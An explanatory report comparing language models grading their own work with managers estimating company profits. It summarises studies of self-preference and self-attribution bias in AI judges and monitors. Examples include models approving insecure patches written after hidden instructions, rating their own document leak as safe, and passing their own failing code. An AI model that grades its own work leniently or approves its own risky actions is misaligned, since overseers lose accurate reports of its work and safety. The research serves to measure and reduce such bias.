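# When AI systems evaluate their own outputs, and what accounting's experience of self-valuation teaches

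## What does it mean for a model to grade its own work, and why compare it with accounting?

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the output of language models. Often the judge is the model that produced the output, or a copy or closely related model, so its judgement is a self-assessment. Company managers have been in a similar position for much longer, because they prepare the accounts by which investors judge them, and those accounts depend on the managers' own estimates. This report compares the two cases because researchers in accounting and finance have spent decades measuring how managers' position affects the figures they report.

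Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) to fix a bug. The agent edits the code and opens a pull request, a formal proposal to add the change to the project. Somebody should review the change before it is merged, but the programmer has a dozen other pull requests waiting, so they ask the same agent whether this one is safe to merge. The agent replies that it is.

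Models commonly grade their own work. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution, but data from public code also suggests the practice is common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) covers 248,641 agent-written pull requests that received at least one AI review. In 208,145 of them, at least one reviewer came from the same product as the author. Many other agent-written pull requests get no review at all, according to work by Duma and colleagues summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

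Self-review can be much more careful than the programmer's quick question. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, describes the process Anthropic published for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's model Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code. Claude runs the tests, a second instance reads the change in a fresh conversation, several more look for bugs, and others vote on each finding. Between June and September 2026, the team came to merge more than twice as many changes, and the share it had to undo fell by more than 40%. Failing tests also block a merge, so Claude's reviewing can't explain all of the improvement. paddo objects that every reviewer is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29. One developer's logs are weak evidence, and a second review by anyone tends to find something. Still, UT Austin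 now teaches a stricter default in its course slides, which is that the agent that built a change should not give the final verdict on it.

### Four uses of a model's grade

What a wrong grade costs depends on what people do with it.

Some grades are scores on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. AI judges already help rank models on leaderboards, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Grading errors distort a ranking only when they affect some models more than others. Adding five points to every model's score leaves the order unchanged. But if a judge adds five points only to models from its own family, one that is actually three points behind an unrelated model finishes two points ahead, which can lead customers to pick the worse product.

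In training, the grade can serve as a reward, with the model's weights adjusted to make highly graded outputs more likely. Brodsky's *Who watches the AI watchers?* discusses an early example, Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator, a judge model that learned from AI-generated data and agreed with human judgements 88.7% of the time on a test called RewardBench. Disagreeing about one time in nine may be tolerable on a leaderboard, where some errors cancel, but it is a bigger problem in training, which makes the model produce more of whatever the judge overrates. In the same article, Kush Varshney of IBM compares this effect to holding a microphone close to a loudspeaker.

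A grade can also be an approval, as when an agent proposes to run a command, forward an email or merge a patch and a model decides whether to allow it. A wrong refusal wastes time, but a wrong approval may do irreversible harm, which a good average record does not make up for. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested approvals of patches with security holes, which the models had written because they followed instructions hidden in the code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

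Certification is the decision that a model is fit for release, and developers now use existing models to help assess new ones. A single grade then covers every copy of the model and every user. An error can also spread to the other three uses, because the certified model may later score, reward and approve its successors' work.

### Profit as an estimate

A company's profit is partly an estimate made by its own managers. Lev (2003), in *Corporate Earnings*, illustrates this with General Electric's accounts for 2001. Bank statements could confirm the $9.082 billion in cash and equivalents that GE reported, but not its $13.7 billion profit. To calculate that profit, GE's managers had to estimate how much their customers would fail to repay ($2.5 billion), how quickly equipment and other long-lived assets were losing value ($7.1 billion), and how profitable some long-term service contracts would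 be.

Counting only cash would avoid these guesses, but cash often moves in a different period from the work. Suppose a firm spends $600 in December to make a machine and sells it that month for $1,000 on credit. The customer pays in February. On a cash basis, the firm lost $600 in December and made $1,000 in February, although it did all the work in December. Accrual accounting records the sale when it happens. The accrual is the part of reported profit that is not cash received or paid in the period.

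The firm must also allow for the chance that the customer never pays. A manager who puts that chance at 5% deducts $50 and reports a December profit of $350. Since $600 in cash went out, the accrual is $950. A manager who puts the chance at 1% deducts $10 and reports $390 on the same sale. If the customer then pays in full, the unused allowance returns to profit:

| | December | February | Total |
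|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | −$600 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Profit, 5% allowance | $350 | $50 | $400 |
| Accrual, 5% allowance | $950 | −$950 | $0 |
| Profit, 1% allowance | $390 | $10 | $400 |
| Accrual, 1% allowance | $990 | −$990 | $0 |

The estimate moves profit between periods without changing the total, so a generous estimate in December leaves the manager with less profit to report in February.

Regulators accept this discretion because the estimates are informative. The IFRS Foundation, whose board writes international accounting standards, holds that accrual accounts give a better basis for assessing a firm's performance than cash receipts and payments alone. In support, Lev cites his own work with Zarowin, which found that reported earnings track share prices and returns more closely than operating cash flows do. A manager can abuse a forecast of warranty claims, but the forecast contains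 information about the future that last month's cash does not.

The credit sale settles in two months, but other estimates stay open for years. A private equity fund buys stakes in companies that mostly do not trade on an exchange, so it usually has no daily market price for them and may learn what a stake is worth only when it sells. Until then, the fund's manager estimates what the holdings are worth and reports that value less debts, the net asset value. Brown, Gredil and Kaplan, in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, point out that managers may be tempted to manipulate these values because they report them while asking investors for money for the next fund. The IFRS Foundation acknowledges that nobody can determine whether an estimate of an unobservable price is accurate. It asks preparers to label the figure as an estimate, explain its limits, and choose and apply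 a suitable method without error.

An auditor is an accountant from outside the firm who examines its accounts on behalf of the people who will rely on them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of American public companies. Its standard *AS 1000* (2024) requires an auditor to be independent of the company both in fact and in appearance, and to assume neither that its managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. The auditor seeks "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence short of certainty, that the accounts contain no misstatement large enough to matter to investors. The auditor then gives an opinion on the accounts, but the managers write them and remain responsible for them.

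Earnings management falls between an honest estimate and a lie. It is the use of judgement in accounts or transactions to move reported profit towards a desired figure. A well-known definition by Healy and Wahlen, quoted by Needles, Powers and Senyigit, adds that the purpose is to mislead some stakeholders about performance or to influence contracts that depend on the reported numbers. In *The "Numbers Game"* (1998), Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, gave a typical example in which companies overestimate their future losses on loans, returns and warranties in good years, and draw on the surplus in bad ones. He called such reserves cookie jars.

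Fraud goes further and means breaking accounting rules or inventing facts. Lev recalls the disk-drive maker Miniscribe, which packaged bricks, shipped them to distributors as disk drives and recorded $4.3 million in sales.

The line between earnings management and ordinary accounting is harder to draw, because it can depend entirely on intention. Becker (2003), summarising an article by Dechow and Skinner, gives the example of a software firm that postpones part of the revenue from each sale because it still owes the customer support. It postpones more in strong years than in weak ones, so its profits are smoother than its cash flows. This is normal practice, but if the managers made the same entries to hit a profit target, some regulators would call it earnings management.

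### What the two settings share

In both settings, the assessor knows things that the reader does not. Managers can see inside the firm, while investors depend on the published accounts. An agent that has just written a patch still has in its context the files it opened and the fixes it abandoned, while the programmer may see only the finished change. A model may also know things about itself that other models do not. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data could. This is a reason to want self-assessments, since they may contain information that no outsider has.

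Both assessors also have discretion. A model can give its patch eight out of ten instead of six, just as a company can set its bad-debt allowance at 1% instead of 5%. A reader may doubt either number but will struggle to prove it wrong at the time.

The assessment also affects the assessor, though for models the effect varies. GE's 2001 formula for managers' bonuses, which Lev quotes, set aside 10% of the amount by which earnings exceeded 5% of invested capital, so above that threshold another $100 million of reported profit meant another $10 million for bonuses. When a model's grade becomes its training reward, the link is about as direct, because the grade changes the model's weights. When the grade is an approval, it determines whether the model's proposed action goes ahead. A benchmark score or a release certificate need not change the model at all, but it matters a good deal to the company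 selling the model.

### Where the comparison is weak

Managers have intentions and, unlike a model, they draw a salary and can be sued by shareholders. They can gain from misreporting earnings. Lev reports that in 2002 the SEC accused Xerox of an accounting scheme that had helped its executives collect $5 million in performance pay and more than $30 million from selling shares. Managers can also lose by it. Wu, whose data Lev uses, identified 1,068 cases between 1977 and 2000 in which companies restated their earnings. Shareholders then brought class action suits against 232 of the firms, and 193 of the firms replaced their management.

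A model's leniency, meaning the amount by which its self-assessment exceeds the true quality of the work, may have no motive. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so a misconception that led one copy to write a bug may lead the other to miss it. Familiarity is another possible cause. Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own output over work of equal or better quality, and earlier research cited by Khullar and colleagues traced it to text that the model finds predictable. Khullar and colleagues consider the models in their experiments very unlikely to be scheming, yet the leniency they measured had some of the same consequences as collusion would. Ratings shifted greatly when a patch appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, but little when the model was simply told that it had written the patch.

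A remedy that works in one field therefore may not work in the other. Fines and prison sentences have no obvious use against bias that comes from familiarity. Khullar and colleagues recommend that developers copy a patch into a new conversation and ask again, as a fairly easy way around the failures they found. That would not work for a manager, who cannot forget having run the company.

However, the contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Lev suspects that most managers who manipulate earnings are optimists trying to keep the support of lenders and suppliers until business improves, rather than trying to enrich themselves. Human motives also affect AI evaluation, because people with salaries and lawyers choose the judge model, write its instructions and decide which scores to publish. Certification is therefore the use that most resembles ordinary accounting.

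Accounting researchers cannot observe intentions, so they look for patterns in reported profits that the underlying business does not explain. Researchers can look for the same kind of pattern in a model's grades without first deciding whether the model has motives.

### Three sources of error

A self-assessment can go wrong because the assessor gains from a particular answer, shares the producer's blind spots, or is not good at judging. These errors can look alike in any one grade but should differ over many grades. Errors from incentives favor the answer the assessor gains from, and should shrink when that gain is removed. An unskilled judge passes bad work whoever wrote it, and probably fails some good work too.

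When a producer and an assessor share blind spots, their errors are correlated, meaning that they go wrong on the same items more often than they would by chance. Suppose 10% of an agent's patches contain a serious fault, and a reviewer misses one fault in five. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, 2% of patches get through with a fault. But if half of the faults come from misconceptions that the reviewer shares, and it misses all of those, 6% get through (5% from the shared misconceptions and 1% from the rest), even if the reviewer still catches four faults in five in other people's code.

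A check is independent if its errors and incentives do not depend on those of the producer. An auditor who is afraid of losing the client does not meet this standard, and neither does a second copy of a model that has nothing at stake but may make the same errors as the first. Garg worries that the best monitor for a model might be one built on the same base model, with the same blind spots. In Garg's experiment, which used stories, the judges favoured work from their own model family only slightly. That is mildly reassuring about favouritism, but judges can still share the author's blind spots without favouring its work.

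Telling the sources apart is hard even with good records. Lev reports that in 2001 Merrill Lynch assumed its pension investments would return 6.6%, while Bank of New York assumed 10.5%. A higher assumption lowers reported pension costs and so raises profit. Merrill Lynch's investments returned 7.9% that year, while Bank of New York's lost 31.63%. Bank of New York had an incentive to be optimistic, but it may also just have forecast badly in a terrible year for markets, and one year's figures are not enough to tell which.

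When a model judges poorly, it can easily look as if it is favouring its own work. *IA como juez* (Blanco, 2026) describes an informal test in which ten models marked answers that a program had already checked for correctness. The models accepted wrong answers in 160 of 400 verdicts. Only two of them, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, were more lenient with their own mistakes, accepting 42% and 38% of them where other judges accepted 12%. The judge's ability to solve the problem itself mattered most, and hiding the author's name does not help a judge that cannot solve it.

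## Do models overrate their own answers once quality is held equal?

Some models do overrate their own answers, but controlled experiments find a smaller and less consistent effect than early experiments did, and some models underrate their own work. Even without favouritism, a judge model can choose its own answer because that answer is better, or because the question is so hard for the judge that it is close to guessing. Since 2024, researchers have tried to rule out these explanations one at a time.

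*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided influential early evidence. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who had written which. All three tended to favour their own summaries and could identify them to some extent. GPT-4 did so with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

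The researchers suspected that models preferred their own summaries because they recognised them. To test this, they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The same relationship held for versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, so the training itself probably didn't cause the preference. In these experiments, "self" means only that the same model wrote and judged the text, so the results don't require a model to have a concept of itself.

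However, Panickssery and colleagues had not established which summaries were better, and a model that writes better summaries should prefer its own. They answered this objection indirectly. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary in 70 of 100 comparisons with GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in 50 of the same 100. If the two agreed about quality, these counts would add up to 100, but they add up to 120. So in at least 20 comparisons each model prefers its own summary, and they can't both be right. The real scores showed this kind of excess, but different tastes could also produce it. A model that favors brevity will write short summaries and then prefer them, and it might rate anyone else's short summaries just as highly.

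### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) removed the doubt about quality by using questions with checkable answers: maths problems, multiple-choice factual questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The judges saw every pair in both orders, because many models tend to favour the answer in a particular position.

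Most of the self-preference among strong models was justified. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the researchers looked at cases where only one of the two answers was right and the judge chose its own. The judge's own answer was the right one in 96.6% of these cases for Qwen2.5-72B and 95.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately on all three kinds of task.

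But when Qwen2.5-72B had answered a maths problem wrongly and the other model had answered it correctly, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Most of a strong model's votes for itself can still be deserved, because it is rarely wrong. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. It chooses its own answer on 92 of those 95, and on four of the five it got wrong. Then 92 of its 96 votes for itself (96%) are deserved, but it has also preferred its own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. That may hardly affect an average score, but it is a serious weakness in a reviewer whose job is to catch those five errors.

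Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, put both kinds of mistake into one formula. They define bias as the rate at which a judge chooses its own answer, minus the rate at which its answer really is the better one (its accuracy). This works out as:

Bias = (1 − accuracy) × (rate of choosing its own worse answer) − accuracy × (rate of rejecting its own better answer)

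The first term is unearned credit and the second is unrecognised merit. Suppose a judge's answer is better than its rival's on 70 of 100 questions. The judge chooses its own answer on 63 of those 70 and on 18 of the other 30. It chooses its own answer 81 times in total, although that answer is better only 70 times, so the bias is 11 percentage points. Unearned credit adds 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or 18 points, and unrecognised merit subtracts 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 points.

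The subtraction can hide a judge's mistakes. If the same judge also rejected 18 of its 70 better answers, its measured bias would be zero, even though it would still have chosen 18 of its own worse ones. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on how often a judge chooses its own answer when that answer is worse, which is 60% of the time in this example.

### Favouritism or a hard question?

A rate of 60% suggests only slight favouritism, because a judge choosing at random would score 50%. The sample is also unusual. It contains only the 30 questions on which the judge itself did badly, so the judge is likely to have trouble telling a good answer from a bad one, whoever wrote them. In Blanco's informal test, too, a judge's ability to solve the problem mattered more than whose answer it was marking.

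Roytburg and colleagues devised a control for this. They keep the judge, the question and the better answer, but replace the judge's own worse answer with a worse answer from another model, so the judge has no answer of its own to prefer. If it chooses the substitute 54% of the time in the example above, then 54 of the original 60 points had nothing to do with authorship. That leaves six points of self-preference, 90% less than the original figure.

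The real results were close to that on average. Across models and tasks, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference and left 10.4%. This is an average of percentage falls, and a fall can exceed 100% when a judge is harder on its own worse answers than on other models' worse answers. The average therefore conceals large differences:

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
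|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths (MATH500) | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths (MATH500) | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Factual questions (MMLU) | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Programming (MBPP+) | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Programming (MBPP+) | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
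| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The third column averages the probabilities that the judge gives to each choice, whereas Chen and colleagues counted final verdicts, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. A statistically significant excess remained in 28 of the 54 combinations of model and task. Some of these results rest on very few questions because strong models make few mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's 20 points in maths come from only 20 wrong answers.

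The last row seems to conflict with the original finding. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own worse summaries than other models' worse summaries. But the other models' summaries may have been better, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were biased against themselves. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and two summaries can both lose to a third without being equally bad. The summaries substituted for GPT-4's also came from later models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B.

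Having judges reason step by step before deciding is a popular remedy. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this, but the benefit is inconsistent once the control is applied. Reasoning cut Llama-3.3-70B's excess on factual questions from 23.3 points to 9.7, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's excess in maths from −2.8 points to 18.4. Reasoning may help a judge find its mistake, or it may let the judge repeat the argument that led to it.

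### Are stronger models fairer?

Within a family, larger models often show more self-preference. On factual questions, Roytburg and colleagues measured an excess of 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested on that task, which has 3 billion parameters. The excess rose with each increase in model size, reaching 19.3 points at 72 billion parameters. The Llama models followed a similar pattern. One possible reason is that a small model has low confidence in its answer to a hard question and so is less likely to favor it when judging, while a large model confidently gives the same wrong answer both when it answers and when it judges.

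A comparison across many model families gives a less orderly result. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. The researchers then asked each model to choose between its own answer and one whose average score was within 0.25 points of it, which they treated as equally good. They counted a choice only if the model made it with the two answers shown in both orders.

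Even an impartial judge will sometimes choose its own answer, so the researchers needed a baseline. They gave each judge pairs of equally good answers by other models and measured how often it chose one designated answer in both orders of presentation. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, an excess of 30.7 points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three did neither.

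Stronger models were not reliably less biased. Yang and colleagues also gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and 13 of the 20 models identified it at least 80% of the time. Of these 13, six favoured their own answers by more than eight points, four favoured others' answers by more than eight, and three fell in between. The quality of a model's own answers had no clear relationship with its bias either.

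Many of the pairs classified as equal in quality may not have been equal, because the scoring models disagreed with each other by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap that counted as equal. Human reviewers agreed with the classification in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases, which is respectable but leaves room for error. The baseline is also an average over other models' answers in every style. If a judge rates answers with bullet points higher and uses many bullet points itself, its own answers will beat that baseline even if it rates other models' bulleted answers just as highly. Some of what Yang and colleagues call self-preference may therefore come from judges preferring different styles, a possibility that Panickssery and colleagues could not exclude.

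*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied judges that mark one answer at a time against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, which should leave less room for taste than a looser marking scheme. In one experiment, each criterion was whether a program would pass a particular test. The researchers could check the judge's answer by running the test, so they could count how often a judge passed a program that had failed.

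GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it also favored its own programs the most. It wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures, or 38%, but only 1.9% of failures by unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, while Gemma 3 27B passed its own failures and others' at almost the same rate. Qwen3 235B passed its own slightly less often, though the difference was within the margin of error. GPT-5's errors on its own programs barely lowered its overall accuracy because its own failures made up a tiny share of the programs it judged.

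Another benchmark, IFEval, uses simple instructions as criteria, such as using no commas. Only two of the 12 judges clearly preferred their own answers there, and neither was GPT-5. More reasoning did not reduce GPT-5's ratio there. The size of the effect thus depends heavily on what the judge has to check.

Self-preference can change a published score when the criteria are looser. Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, which grades medical conversations on everything from accuracy to tone. It has no answer key, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of a panel of models. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, which could easily change the order of the leading models. The small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria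 about accuracy.

Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when a judge chose between two answers side by side than when it marked each answer separately. Panickssery, Chen, Roytburg, Yang and their colleagues relied largely or entirely on side-by-side choices, so their figures may overstate the bias in systems that mark one answer at a time.

### Recognition, familiarity and uncertainty

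Recognition is the explanation that best fits the name "self-preference". Panickssery and colleagues tested it a second way by labelling each summary with its author and then swapping the labels. On the XSUM articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the other author's summary when it carried their own name. On the CNN/DailyMail articles, the swap made no clear difference. Labels also had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, where a patch's position in the conversation mattered far more.

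Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges to guess whether they had written each answer. On the programming tests, when judges recognised a failed program as their own, they wrongly passed it 1.88 times as often as they passed other models' failures. When they did not recognise it, the ratio was 0.72, so they were stricter with their own work than with others'. The gap was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. Recognition may not cause the leniency, though, because a judge that finds a program convincing may be more likely to guess that it wrote it.

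A model could prefer its own text because the text is familiar, even if it doesn't recognize the text as its own. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to the token that comes next. If that probability is always one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A model writes by choosing tokens it considers probable, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. A judge that favors predictable text will therefore tend to favor its own.

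If judges favor their own text because it is familiar, they should be equally generous to another model's text that is just as predictable. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing only the most predictable quarter of the texts each judge saw. There, judges still wrongly passed their own failing programs 1.48 times as often as other models' failing programs. The ratio was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity therefore doesn't explain the programming result, but it may explain much of the weaker preference elsewhere. The less predictable texts included too few of the judge's own to test this.

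Uncertainty is a different explanation, because an uncertain judge can vote for its own wrong answers without preferring them. Roytburg and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy, which is highest when a judge splits its probability evenly between two answers and zero when it is certain. On questions a judge had answered badly, its entropy was much the same whether it was judging its own answer or a substitute (correlation 0.85), so the uncertainty came from the question rather than from whose answer it was. Consistent with this, Pombal and colleagues found that judges showed no excess for the shortest quarter of their own programs but a ratio of 5.3 for the longest quarter, which is presumably the hardest to check.

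These explanations call for different remedies. Disguising an author's style may help stop a judge from recognising its own answers, but it can't make the judge better at mathematics. Yang and colleagues tried to stop one familiar feature from influencing the whole verdict by having judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. Among four models with a strong self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat. The judges remained about as good at spotting a clearly better answer.

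### Self-preference in hiring

Job applicants use language models to polish their résumés, and employers use language models to screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examined what happens when both use the same model. The researchers took 2,245 human-written résumés and had several models write their own versions. The models preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for content quality.

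The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The disadvantage was greatest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Measures aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own text cut the bias by more than half.

The models' preference for their own writing was particularly strong against human writing, so part of it may be a preference for machine-written prose in general. The right way to separate the two is to substitute another model's text, as in Roytburg and colleagues' control. But losing an interview hurts an applicant just as much if the employer's model favors all chatbot-written résumés, not only its own.

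### What survives the controls

Two comparisons come closest to holding everything but authorship constant. In the first, Roytburg and colleagues repeated their control using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the working differed. Averaged over maths, factual questions and programming, Llama-3.3-70B still preferred its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight judges showed no excess preference for their own versions. Because both texts reach the same wrong answer, a misconception about the answer can't easily explain the remaining preference. Recognition of their own text could explain it, as could a preference for a particular way of setting out an argument.

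GPT-5 writes better code than most models, so its failures tend to be subtler, and that alone would make them harder to catch. For the second comparison, Pombal and colleagues therefore looked only at 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own program about 5.5 times as often as Claude's (margin of error 3.1 to 12.8), which is much smaller than the original factor of 20 but still large.

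A shared misconception remains a serious possibility here. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so GPT-5 may be failing to detect a mistake that it made and Claude did not. Running the test would immediately reveal the mistake.

A finding of no significant self-preference in one model may not hold for its successor. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3-0324 favoured its own answers by a statistically insignificant 2.4 points, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured its own by 22.6 points.

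## Do models go easier on an action they have just taken?

In some experiments, models judge an action more leniently when they have just taken it. Experiments on self-preference compare a model's answer with a different answer, so researchers have to separate favouritism from real differences in quality. In the experiments described here, researchers keep the same patch, email or sum and change only where it appears in the conversation, so the quality of the work can't explain a change in the model's judgement.

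A chat model receives a conversation as one long document, with markers showing which parts came from the user and which came from the model (the "assistant"). Developers can put any text in either part, which makes such experiments possible. They can present a patch as someone else's work by putting it in a user message, or as the model's own by putting it in an earlier assistant turn.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents the action as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues tested for it in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using three formats. In the fresh-context format, the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appears in the assistant's last turn and the user then asks for a rating, as when a programmer asks an agent whether the patch it has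 just written is safe to merge. In the same-turn format, the model acts and rates the action in a single reply.

In one task, the models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers could check the patches by running tests. In another, the models rated the risk of insecure patches they had written after following hidden instructions, or decided whether to approve them. Other tasks involved phishing emails, fake virus warnings and an office assistant with the chance to leak confidential documents.

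### How much worse the judgements get

The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well ratings separate passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two passing patches get 9 and 6, and two failing patches get 5 and 3. Both passing patches are rated above both failing ones, so the AUROC is 1. If the reviewer gives the first failing patch 7 instead of 5, the passing patch has the higher rating in only three of the four possible pairings, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

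Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 at baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from about 1% at baseline to about 8% and 11%, respectively.

If the reviewer in the example adds one point to all four original ratings, the AUROC stays at 1, and a programmer who used to merge anything rated 6 or more can raise the threshold to 7. But if only a failing patch gains two points, no threshold separates the passing patches from the failing ones. A threshold of 6 lets the failing patch through, and a threshold of 8 blocks a passing one. The researchers found that failing patches gained more than passing ones in ratings of GPT-5's code. One reason may be that a patch already rated 9 has little room to rise, but the programmer loses the same information whatever the reason.

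However, it isn't clear that the same judge produced the 0.99 and the lower figures. Khullar and colleagues describe 0.99 in one place as the baseline for a model's own patches, and in another as the result for patches the judge did not write. Their chart of the uneven pattern compares GPT-5 rating its own code with Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code. If the judges differ, the conversation may not explain all of the fall. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 often passes its own failed programs, and starting a new conversation would not prevent that.

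Other results do hold the judge constant. For each pairing of a judge and a patch's author, Khullar and colleagues measured how much the judge's ratings changed when the patch moved from a fresh conversation to the previous-turn format. Ratings of correctness rose most when the judge had written the patch. In reply to a reader's question, they explained that judges showed little leniency towards their own patches in a fresh conversation. The bias in these coding tasks thus seems to occur only when the model wrote the patch and the patch appears in the model's own part of the conversation.

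The fivefold rise in approvals of unsafe patches in one setting also comes from asking the same model about the same patches. But a developer can't work out from the ratio alone how many unsafe patches would get through, because approval could have risen from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%.

Some individual ratings reversed completely. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but they were five to ten times as frequent as reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, found a milder average shift. Models that were forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

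### Why saved examples can mislead

Developers often test a monitor, meaning a model that checks actions for errors or danger, on a fixed collection of saved actions. Usually the monitor did not produce those actions, so the test leaves out one of the conditions that the bias seems to need. With saved patches, Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 even in the same-turn and previous-turn formats. A developer would conclude that the format was harmless, although the figures for a model's own patches were 0.89 and 0.92. (The doubt about different judges applies to this comparison too.)

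The developer may also set the approval bar too low. Suppose a bar of 7 blocks 95 of 100 failing patches in the saved collection. If the monitor gives its own failing patches two extra points, any that would have scored 5 or 6 now get through. Asking for a rating as a follow-up question also takes less computation than starting again, because the model can reuse its processing of the conversation. Developers therefore have a reason to choose this format, which looks safer than it is when tested on saved examples.

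Tests on saved examples can still reveal the bias. Models rated saved computer-use actions as less risky when the actions appeared to be their own. On saved essays about ethical dilemmas, Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient on average when the essay appeared as its own, but seven of the ten models were harsher, including Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points. All these tasks were short, and the researchers did not test the long sessions in which coding agents now do much of their work.

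### Labels and extra reasoning

Khullar and colleagues varied whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author of an insecure patch. These labels typically changed a model's average rating of such patches by less than half a point.

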